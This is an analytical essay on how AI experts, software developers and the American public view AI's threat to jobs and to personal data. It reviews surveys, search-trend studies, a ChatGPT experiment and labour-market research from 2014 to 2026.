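The two sides largely agreed about how the technology would develop but disagreed about its effect on employment. Vint Cerf, a vice president at Google, argued that technology had historically created more jobs than it destroyed. Stowe Boyd, a technology analyst, cited Frey and Osborne's new estimate as evidence that machines could affect up to half of all jobs. John Markoff of the New York Times complained that he couldn't choose the answer he believed, which was that nobody could predict the outcome. The even split may make the experts look more certain than they were.

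Pew and Elon University canvassed experts again from 4 July to 6 August 2018 (Pew Research Center, *About this canvassing of experts*, 2018), only weeks after the survey in which Americans rated data privacy the most important of 13 AI problems and unemployment the 12th. They asked the experts whether AI would leave most people better off by 2030. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger, 2018) reports that 63% of the 979 respondents were hopeful and 37% were not.

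Anderson and colleagues grouped the experts' concerns into five themes: loss of control over one's life, abuse of data, job loss, dependence on machines, and "mayhem" such as autonomous weapons and cybercrime. They list data abuse before job loss but give no counts, so the order doesn't show that more experts worried about data abuse than about job loss. The question included the phrase "autonomy and agency", which probably encouraged experts to write about losing control.

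Michael Roberts, the first head of ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, took part both times. In 2014 he warned that software capable of substantial work was "years, not decades away" and expected it to cause great pain. In 2018 he wrote that a digital assistant has to know more about people to be more useful to them, and that people usually choose convenience over privacy. His answers probably differ because only the first question was about jobs. They are therefore weak evidence that his worries moved from jobs to privacy, the opposite of the change that the public supposedly went through.

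Amy Webb, who runs a forecasting firm, seems to have become gloomier about work. In 2014 she disagreed that new technologies would permanently displace most workers. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released, she expected AI to put a large number of people permanently out of work. The two statements are compatible, since a large number of workers can still be a minority, but they differ in emphasis.

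### AI experts and the public in 2024

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) compares two Pew surveys from 2024. One covered 5,410 American adults in August, and the other covered 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October.

To find the experts, Pew listed everyone who had presented or published at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, leaving out people who lived abroad. It found email addresses for 7,933 of them. So few people answered the first invitations that Pew rewrote them and offered a $25 gift card. Eventually, 12% of the people on the list took part.

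The general survey had an even lower overall response rate, 3%, but Pew could weight those answers to match the adult population. It couldn't do the same for the experts, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole group.

The conferences included a major research meeting (NeurIPS), a summit on AI in finance and a conference on fair algorithms, so an "expert" could be a student who trains models, a law professor who studies biased software or a manager who sells AI to banks. Two-thirds of the experts worked at universities and 21% at private companies. Three-quarters were men, and 40% were students.

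In the survey, 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. Another 33% of experts expected little difference, and 19% expected more jobs. Pew also asked both groups how concerned they were about seven possible harms, and the table shows the percentage of each group who were "extremely" or "very" concerned. Some figures are sums of two rounded percentages, so they could be off by a point.

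| Harm | Public | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People using AI to impersonate others | 78% | 65% |
| Misuse of people's personal information | 70% | 59% |
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% | 52% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |

The public's answers are some of the best evidence on the common claim about jobs and privacy. Almost two years after ChatGPT's release, Pew asked the same probability sample about both harms, using the same scale. Concern about misuse of personal information was 14 points higher than concern about job loss, and 40% were extremely concerned about misuse, compared with 28% about job loss. The word "misused" implies wrongdoing, which may have added a few points, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

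Job loss concerned the experts least of the seven harms, 34 points behind the misuse of personal information. Two in five were "not too" or "not at all" concerned about job loss. Privacy also came up in Pew's 30 longer interviews with some of the experts. One described face scans at airports and wondered whether a traveller could really refuse and still catch the flight.

### Which jobs the experts expect to disappear

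The experts were worried about some occupations. Pew asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in ten occupations, and asked each half of the sample about five of them.

| Occupation | Public expecting fewer jobs | Experts expecting fewer jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Factory workers | 67% | 60% |
| Journalists | 59% | 60% |
| Software engineers | 48% | 50% |
| Musicians | 45% | 35% |
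| Teachers | 43% | 31% |
| Truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Mental health therapists | 29% | 27% |
| Doctors | 28% | 18% |
| Lawyers | 23% | 38% |
| Average of the ten | 45% | 45% |

On average, the experts were just as likely as the public to expect job losses in a given occupation, but 25 percentage points less likely to expect them in the economy as a whole. This is partly because the public answered "not sure" about particular occupations more often than the experts did. Excluding those answers raises the public's average to 55% and the experts' to 48%. That seven-point gap is still much smaller than the 33-point gap for the whole economy, calculated the same way.

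The experts may have expected AI to create new jobs in other occupations, as Cerf did in 2014. One interviewee, however, thought AI would create perhaps ten jobs for every thousand it took away, and asked what would happen to truck drivers. The ten occupations Pew asked about are also only a small part of the economy, so the experts could have been more hopeful about the others.

Surveys show little sign that technologists became more pessimistic about employment after ChatGPT's release. In 2014, 48% of respondents expected AI to displace more jobs than it created. In 2024, 43% of the experts who gave an opinion expected fewer jobs. The comparison is rough, since the earlier question covered about 11 years and the later one 20, and the earlier group included many people who knew more about the internet than about AI. Even the later survey is fairly old for this technology. The experts answered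 it in autumn 2024, before most programmers used AI agents.

### A German comparison

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), a study from RWTH Aachen University in Germany, found a similar gap between 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public. Each person rated how likely, risky and beneficial 15 short scenarios were, and how good or bad they were overall. The scenarios were drawn at random from a list of 71 that included "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat".

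The experts generally thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risks less weight relative to benefits in their overall judgments. The two groups gave similar ratings to AI that makes medical diagnoses and to criminals using AI, but they disagreed about AI deciding court cases or making political decisions.

Each of the 119 experts rated 15 scenarios, so only about 25 experts rated any one scenario, compared with about 235 members of the public. The overall finding that experts worry less than the public is therefore much more reliable than the result for any single scenario about work or personal data.

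### Software workers

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, surveys developers every year. More than 49,000 took part in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). That year, 64% said AI was not a threat to their job, down from 68% in 2024, according to Tech Brew (2025). The other 36% includes anyone who was unsure, so the share who saw a threat may be smaller.

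In samples this large, a four-point change is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come from a change in who answered. Our World in Data warns in *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) that Stack Overflow's respondents choose to take part and may not represent developers worldwide. Programmers who now take their questions to a chatbot have less reason to visit the site and see the survey. Both results date from after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether the release made programmers more afraid.

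Far more developers were concerned about data. Stack Overflow (2025) reported that 81% agreed they were concerned about the security and privacy of data when using AI agents, and 87% were concerned about accuracy. The shares who strongly agreed were almost equal, at 56% for security and privacy and 57% for accuracy.

The 81% for privacy and the 36% for jobs can't be compared directly as measures of fear, because agreeing that one has "concerns" about a product is easier than calling it a threat to one's job, and the privacy statement also covered security. Many who agreed with the privacy statement had little experience of agents, since only 31% of respondents used them at work.

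Programmers' privacy concerns may also involve other people's information. A programmer who lets an agent search a hospital's database may expose patients' records or her employer's code, with little risk to her own personal information. Companies worry about this too, and 28% of respondents agreed that their employer's security rules prevented them from using agents. Even so, 84% of respondents in the same survey used AI tools in their work or planned to.

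Job loss topped the list of general AI risks that most concerned web developers in the 2026 State of Web Dev AI survey. Greif (2026), who publishes the survey, presents the results in *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026*. Greif also singles out military use and environmental damage as serious worries, but doesn't mention privacy. Military use may have ranked high because the Pentagon's use of AI was in the news at the time.

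The two surveys used different questions, so their results don't show that programmers' worries shifted from privacy in 2025 to jobs in 2026. Stack Overflow asked people to rate statements about agents, while Greif's survey had them choose from a list of general risks. People could easily have given both answers on the same day. Stack Overflow's own figures will also be harder to compare over time. Our World in Data notes that its 2026 survey no longer asked respondents whether they were developers by profession and reworded its question about AI use.

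### Do experts worry less because they know more?

In Pew's survey, experts were calmer than the public about jobs, but just as worried about bias and slightly more worried about inaccurate information. Understanding AI better may explain why they were calmer about jobs, but it doesn't seem to have made them less afraid of AI's harms in general. They didn't have a low opinion of what AI could do, either, since 51% thought it would already do a better job of driving people around than professional drivers, compared with 19% of the public.

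Studies of the general public also give mixed results on whether people who know more about AI fear it less. Dreksler and colleagues found that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it, but can be more worried about certain risks. Brauner and colleagues cite research by Lee and others in which people who knew more about ChatGPT considered AI riskier.

People who know how a model works also don't necessarily know how an economy will adjust to it. An engineer can judge whether software will drive a lorry without knowing what work the driver will find next. In the 2014 canvassing, people who largely agreed about the technology were almost evenly divided about jobs.

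### Optimism

In 2024, 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. Brauner and colleagues note that, in research on many technologies, people who see a technology as more useful tend to see it as less risky. This could explain why the experts worried less than the public about jobs, personal data and human connection.

The experts' greater optimism about AI doesn't explain their views on politics and news. Sixty-one percent of them expected AI to harm elections, compared with 50% of the public, and 56% expected it to harm the news people get, compared with 51%. The gap in optimism was widest on work and the economy. For example, 73% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. But this finding is so similar to the one about job loss that it hardly explains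 why the two groups differ there.

Most of the experts were men, who were more positive about AI than women in both groups, but this explains at most a small part of the gap in optimism between the experts and the public. Among the experts, 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 22% of men in the general public.

### Financial interest

People who expect to gain from AI have a reason to play down its harms. Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. If money strongly influenced the experts' opinions, those at companies should be much more positive about AI than those at universities.

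Sixty-three percent of experts at companies expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 55% of those at universities, a barely statistically significant difference. Both figures are far above the public's 17%. The two groups of experts differed more in their trust in industry. Sixty percent of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at companies.

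This is only a partial test, because academics also have a financial interest in AI. Their research grants and consulting fees depend on enthusiasm for the subject, and many of the students in the sample presumably hoped to work for the companies they were asked about. The comparison can show that a company salary makes little difference to general optimism, but not that money has no effect. It also concerns AI's overall impact rather than job loss, where the experts' financial interests might matter more.

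### Exposure

If people fear job loss because AI can do their work, programmers should be more worried than AI researchers, and should have become more worried as AI did more of the programming. It is difficult to check whether programmers are more worried, because Stack Overflow asked developers about their own jobs, while Pew asked AI experts about job loss in general. The groups also overlap, since many AI experts write code for a living. One told Pew they were excited about automating coding even though it was "in competition with my job".

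There is better evidence that programmers' exposure has grown. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) shows that the share of respondents who used AI agents at work every day rose from 14% in its 2025 survey to 37% in a smaller "pulse" survey in April 2026. In Greif's survey, the share of code developers produced with AI rose from 28% to 54% in a year. Job loss was then the top worry, as the exposure explanation predicts, but without a matching list from 2025 we can't tell whether it had moved up.

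In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, half of professional developers used AI tools every day, yet nearly two-thirds of all respondents saw no threat to their jobs. This may be because the tools were unreliable. The survey also found that 66% were frustrated by answers that were almost right, and that more developers distrusted the tools' accuracy than trusted it. Developers who have to correct an AI's mistakes have some reason to think their employers still need them. That reassurance should weaken as the tools improve, which may be why American workers who use AI often are more likely than occasional users to expect to lose their jobs.

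## What set off the changes in concern

American workers' fear of losing their jobs to technology rose twice, by August 2023 and again by August 2026. Concern about personal data was already very high and changed little. The main question is therefore why fear of job loss rose, and why it did so twice.

People may have become more afraid because of ChatGPT's release, later events, their own use of AI, or job losses, whether AI caused those losses or employers only said it did. If using AI makes people more afraid, giving them a chatbot in an experiment should increase their fear. If job losses do, fear should rise along with them. If news stories do, people who have never used a chatbot should also become more worried.

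### Events and poll dates

The table lists the main events and polls in order. The Pew figures are the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI. The Gallup figures are the share of American workers who worried that technology would make their job obsolete.

| Date | Event | Poll |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2021 | — | Gallup: 15% |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | — |
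| 12–18 December 2022 | — | Pew: 38% |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | — |
| 26 March 2023 | Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation | — |
| 31 March–28 April 2023 | Italians lose access to ChatGPT in a dispute over personal data | — |
| 2 May 2023 | Hollywood's writers go on strike; its actors follow on 14 July | — |
| August 2023 | — | Pew: 52%; Gallup: 22% |
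| 28 May 2025 | Fortune reports Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs | — |
| June 2025 | — | Pew: 50% |
| August 2025 | — | Gallup: 20% |
| 28 October 2025 | Amazon confirms 14,000 job cuts | — |
| 28 January 2026 | Amazon cuts another 16,000 jobs | — |
| June 2026 | — | Pew: 52% |
| August 2026 | — | Gallup: 27% |
| 12 October 2026 | Character.AI announces its bankruptcy; a dispute follows over the sale of users' chats | — |

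All the events of 2023 fall between two Pew surveys, so the polls can't show which of them affected concern. Several were about jobs. Goldman Sachs's figure of "300 million jobs" was easy to put in a headline, but it was an estimate of how much work AI might be able to do, not how many people would be dismissed. The striking writers wanted limits on studios' use of AI to write scripts, and the actors wanted control over digital copies of themselves. An actor whose scanned face replaces her in a crowd scene loses a day's work and control over her own image.

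Italy's ban on ChatGPT, the main privacy event of those months, had no visible effect on Americans' concern about privacy. Italy's data protection authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on people's personal data. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and controls. In Pew's May 2023 survey, Americans were about as concerned over companies' use of their data as in 2019, though concern had little room to rise and most may never have heard of the ban.

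Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Pew Research Center (2025) began its survey on 9 June, 12 days after Fortune reported the warning. Only 9% of the people who explained why they rated AI's risks high named job loss, and Gallup's figure on job loss that August was slightly lower than in 2023. Pew hadn't asked the same question in May, so the warning could have had a small effect, but it didn't cause widespread alarm.

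Amazon's layoffs fit the dates better. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) attributed the October cuts partly to AI and partly to over-hiring during the pandemic. Hallam (2026) reported in *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize* that the company told employees in January that it wanted fewer layers and less bureaucracy. According to The Decoder's *New study disrupts the narrative that ChatGPT's launch triggered a job decline*, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that month that they were already seeing cuts in junior positions at their own companies. Gallup found more alarm among workers in February, and a seven-point rise by August. The layoffs may have led some people who ignored Amodei's forecast in May to take it more seriously.

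TechSpot reported in November 2026 that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats from Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. The case could raise concern about privacy, because people had told these characters things they might not tell a friend. But it came too late for any of these polls, and Pew and Gallup haven't repeated their questions since.

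### What Americans searched for in 2025

According to a study reported by PropertyCasualty360, American workers were more concerned about privacy and regulation than about losing their jobs until the week of 19 October 2025. Interest in job loss then rose by 233% from the previous week, which the study attributed to Amazon's job cuts.

Cybernews, a news site staffed by journalists and security experts, ran the study with nexos.ai, a company that sells AI software to businesses. According to Mulcrone's *Why Is Anxiety About AI Tools Outpacing Enthusiasm?*, they used US data from 1 January to 31 October 2025 from Google Trends, which shows how popular a search phrase is relative to other searches. They didn't survey any workers. They sorted the search phrases into five groups: regulation, privacy, bias, misinformation and jobs. Allwork.Space's *AI Anxiety Surges In U.S. Workforce, Privacy Concerns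 Dominate* (2025) gives examples such as "is AI legal", "is AI private" and "AI taking jobs".

Digital Journal's *The enterprise trust gap* reports average scores of 27 for regulation and 26 for privacy, with jobs last. Regulation led until about August, and privacy led after that.

Searches are a poor measure of fear. Someone might ask whether AI is private for a practical reason, such as being about to paste a medical report into a chatbot, and a student can ask whether AI is legal without being anxious. A clerk who fears for her job may look for vacancies instead of searching Google for "AI taking jobs". The study's ranking therefore doesn't show that Americans feared more for their privacy than for their jobs.

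The jump also does not show that interest in jobs overtook interest in privacy. A 233% rise means that interest was 3.3 times as high as the week before. If the score for jobs had been 6, for example, it would have risen to 20, still below the average for privacy.

The dates don't fit the explanation either. The week of 19 October ended on the 25th, and Reuters first reported the planned layoffs on the 27th. *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025) describes another Amazon story from the week of the 19th, a New York Times report that the company was close to replacing more than half a million jobs with robots, partly by not hiring people it would otherwise have needed. If the study's dates are right, this story is a more likely cause, and it was about warehouse robots, which have little to do with ChatGPT.

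An earlier jump presents a similar problem. Between the weeks of 25 May and 22 June, interest in privacy rose by 325% and interest in regulation by 256%. PropertyCasualty360 lists security reports by Microsoft and Anthropic among the possible causes, but Mulcrone dates those reports to around August. Other suggested causes fit the timing better, such as a Texas law on AI and a campaign in Congress over state regulation, both in June.

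A British count of searches gave the opposite ranking. The Independent reports that the marketing agency Vendo Digital found that job security was the most common worry in a year of searches about AI. But people searched for "will AI take my job" only hundreds of times a month, so the ranking reflects a tiny part of the population. The two studies also used different phrases, which could explain the opposite rankings as well as any difference between the countries could.

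### An experiment with ChatGPT

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) randomly assigned who would use AI, so it could test whether using AI makes people more afraid. A survey that finds users more afraid than non-users can't show that AI use caused the fear, because people choose whether to use AI.

Between 19 and 28 July 2023, YouGov recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other 537 to work without it. The tasks were to improve an email about a dispute at work, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a difficult text. The survey typically took 28 minutes, and the best-performing tenth of each group earned a bonus.

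Afterwards, participants said how likely they were to lose their job to AI or other technology within five years. They also said how likely they were to lose it because of their own technological skills or those of someone who might replace them.

Haslberger and colleagues found that people who had used ChatGPT were, on average, about as worried about their jobs as people who had not. The users were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or want the government to limit it. The researchers had predicted that users would fear more for their jobs and think worse of AI.

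Even so, they were more supportive of government-provided training. Haslberger and colleagues think they expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about people who wouldn't. This would fit the wider pattern of people expecting AI to harm other workers more than themselves.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. About one in ten people in the group without ChatGPT thought they might lose their job to someone with better skills. With groups of this size, chance could hide a rise of up to about four percentage points. The experiment should have detected a rise as large as the seven points Gallup found between 2021 and 2023, although Gallup asked a different question.

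The results by education also don't match the American polls. Among people without a degree, using ChatGPT raised the share who feared losing their job to someone with better skills from 6% to 14%. Among graduates the share fell from 11% to 8%, which could be chance. In Gallup's polls, graduates were the ones who became much more worried between 2021 and 2023. If trying ChatGPT had caused that rise, fear should have risen most among graduates in the experiment. However, the experiment's groups are small, and comparing many groups produces some differences by chance.

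Both groups had lived through the release and eight months of news about it, so the experiment can't measure the effect of either. It tests the effect of about half an hour of use on people who already had an account. Many were still beginners, as 23% never used ChatGPT and only 30% used it at least weekly. Men were over-represented, but correcting for this didn't change the main results. Haslberger and colleagues didn't ask about privacy, so the experiment can't show whether using a chatbot makes people worry more about their data.

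### What regular users fear

Among people who use AI at work, heavier users are more afraid of losing their jobs to it. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 American workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked them to estimate the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years.

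Workers put their risk of losing their job at 20% on average, with an average of 25% among those who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't. The typical worker's estimate was lower, because a minority with high estimates pulled the average up. More than half of the non-users (53%) and 40% of the users put the risk below 5%, while about 10% of users thought they were more likely than not to lose their job.

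The 20% is also surprisingly high compared with estimates of the risk of losing a job for any reason. In 2024, American workers put that risk at 13% over the next 12 months, according to a New York Federal Reserve survey that Hartley and colleagues cite. If the risk is the same each year, the chance of losing a job over two years is 1 − 0.87², or about 24%. An AI risk of 20% would leave only about four percentage points for all other causes, such as recessions, bankruptcies and poor management. Naming a particular danger may lead people to exaggerate it, so the 20% probably reflects unease as well as a considered forecast.

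Hartley and colleagues think people become afraid by seeing what AI can do. Each extra ten hours of use a week went with a rise of 3.2 points in the estimated risk, even when they compared people of similar age, education and occupation. What people used AI for mattered too:

| Task | Users with above-average fear | Users with below-average fear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
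| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |

Here "average" means the median, the estimate that divides users into two equal groups. The table shows the share of each group that used AI for the task.

A manager who asks a chatbot to tidy her emails may finish earlier, while a programmer who watches it write a working program has seen it do the central part of his job. This could explain why using AI for writing, the skill that made ChatGPT famous, was more common among the less fearful users. It may also explain why working on an email with a chatbot for half an hour didn't frighten people in the British experiment, especially as ChatGPT in July 2023 could do much less than AI in 2026.

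But the fear could also come first. People who expect AI to replace them may practise using it to stay employable, or a company planning to cut staff may push everyone to use it. Hartley and colleagues didn't assign people to use AI at random, so they can't rule out these explanations. They recruited from a panel of volunteers run by the company Dynata. Earlier waves of the survey asked only AI users about losing their jobs, so the 20% figure for all workers comes from March 2026 alone and can't show whether fear has risen since ChatGPT's release.

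Other surveys confirm that experience with AI affects people's concerns, but not that it always increases fear. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) linked Americans' previous use of chatbots to the direction and strength of their concerns. In a University of South Carolina survey, direct experience strongly shaped people's views about jobs, yet worries about AI replacing jobs had eased slightly since the previous wave.

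Even if using AI does cause fear, growth in the number of users can explain only a small part of the recent national rise. If another 10% of workers had started using AI and their estimates had risen from the non-users' average to the users' average, the national average would have gone up by only 0.7 points. Hartley and colleagues also found that the share of workers using AI levelled off in the second half of 2025, just before fear rose in Gallup's polls, although people may have started using it for more important tasks.

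### Real and reported job losses

Few workers say they have lost a job to AI. In *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed Americans from 30 July to 4 August 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, 6% said they had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% said they had received a promotion they linked to AI.

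The 3% could be too low because Dixon surveyed only people with jobs, which left out anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another. It could also be too high, since workers often don't know why their employer dismissed them. Fewer than 40 people make up that 3%, so a few careless answers would noticeably change the figure.

This figure, which describes the past, differs greatly from the 20% in Hartley and colleagues' survey, which is about the future. Workers may expect AI to replace many more people as it improves, but they would have to expect a very sharp increase, because 20% in two years is about ten times the yearly rate that Dixon's respondents reported.

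Employers have begun to blame AI for more layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November 2026, up 160% from the same months of 2025. About two-thirds of the 214,218 cuts attributed to AI since 2023 came in 2026.

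Over the same months, total announced layoffs fell by 41%, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), and unemployment was only 4.1% in October. The second rise in workers' fear coincided with more layoffs blamed on AI, but not with more layoffs overall. Reported job losses to AI therefore seem to explain the rise better than a general worsening of the job market does. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) puts announced cuts in November 2026 at 75,321, with employers blaming AI for 28% of them. That surge came after Gallup's August survey, so it can't have contributed to the rise.

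Even the 2026 total of job cuts that employers attributed to AI equals fewer than one in a thousand American workers. That total depends on what employers choose to say. Some that hired too many people or are short of money have a reason to blame AI, because it can make their layoffs look like modernisation. Critics call this "AI washing". Workers who read the announcement may become afraid either way, because they can't tell whether AI is the real reason.

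Studies of employment have found little damage to the job market as a whole. The Budget Lab at Yale University and researchers at the Brookings Institution looked for unusually rapid changes in the mix of occupations. Brookings explains that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. The researchers found no discernible disruption 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to *Yale Study* (Alleyne, 2025). The mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that trend had started in 2021.

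Hartley and colleagues also compared occupations with high and low exposure to AI before and after the release. They found no statistically significant effect on job postings or layoffs, but their estimates don't rule out that a ten-point difference in expected AI use raised the monthly chance of becoming unemployed by up to 0.37 percentage points, a third of the usual rate of about 1.1%. When they instead measured exposure by how people use Anthropic's AI, they found a statistically significant fall in job postings. They distrust that result because companies already trying to cut staffing costs may adopt AI faster.

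Young workers may be an exception. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, an American payroll company. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

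Most of the gap came from companies hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. A graduate who never gets a first job doesn't appear in layoff announcements or in Dixon's survey of employed people. This may help explain why young Americans' expectations about jobs worsened so much from 2025 to 2026, even though few workers had lost jobs to AI. Young people may also have been reacting to news about graduates struggling to find work.

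Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they can't show how much of the gap AI caused, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research by Lambert and Schindler in which remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners, explained the fall in entry-level employment better than AI did. The two explanations are hard to separate because many jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI can do (the correlation was 0.7). *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) notes that some studies find no distinct decline in junior hiring after chatbots appeared.

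### Jobs that weakened before the release

Many of these studies treat ChatGPT's release as a natural experiment, dividing time into "before AI" and "after AI" as if a researcher had planned the event. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that the release is a faulty natural experiment. Using monthly American unemployment claims, they estimated that the risk of unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI began rising in early 2022, months before the release, and levelled off after it.

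Interest rates may explain much of why occupations exposed to AI seemed to do worse after ChatGPT's release. The US central bank began raising rates eight months before the release, and higher rates make borrowing more expensive and can discourage hiring. Exposed occupations seemed to do much worse after the release when Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their model, but the effect was no longer significant once they included them. Graduates from 2021 onwards were also less likely than earlier ones to enter exposed jobs, and these gaps, too, opened before the release.

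The claims data don't settle the argument about young workers, because new graduates often can't claim unemployment benefits and many of them don't appear in the data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap they found remained when they accounted for interest rates and remote work, and that it kept widening after interest rates had peaked. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), where they work, also describes research on government data that found less hiring of young workers in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, though some of the trends may have started earlier.

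Frank and colleagues also point out that AI had been improving before ChatGPT, and that the release suddenly changed public awareness of AI, not what AI could do. That makes the release a poor dividing line for studying jobs but a better one for studying fear, since people can't worry about a technology they haven't heard of. But workers in exposed jobs already had reason to worry in early 2022, so graduates' fear may have begun to rise before the release.

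Workers' fear of ordinary layoffs hardly changed in Gallup's polls between 2021 and 2023, so the weaker job market was probably not the main cause of the rise in job fears about AI. Many graduates seem to have worried specifically about machines that could do office work. ChatGPT had made such machines famous, but GPT-4 and the headlines of spring 2023 could have frightened people who never used ChatGPT.
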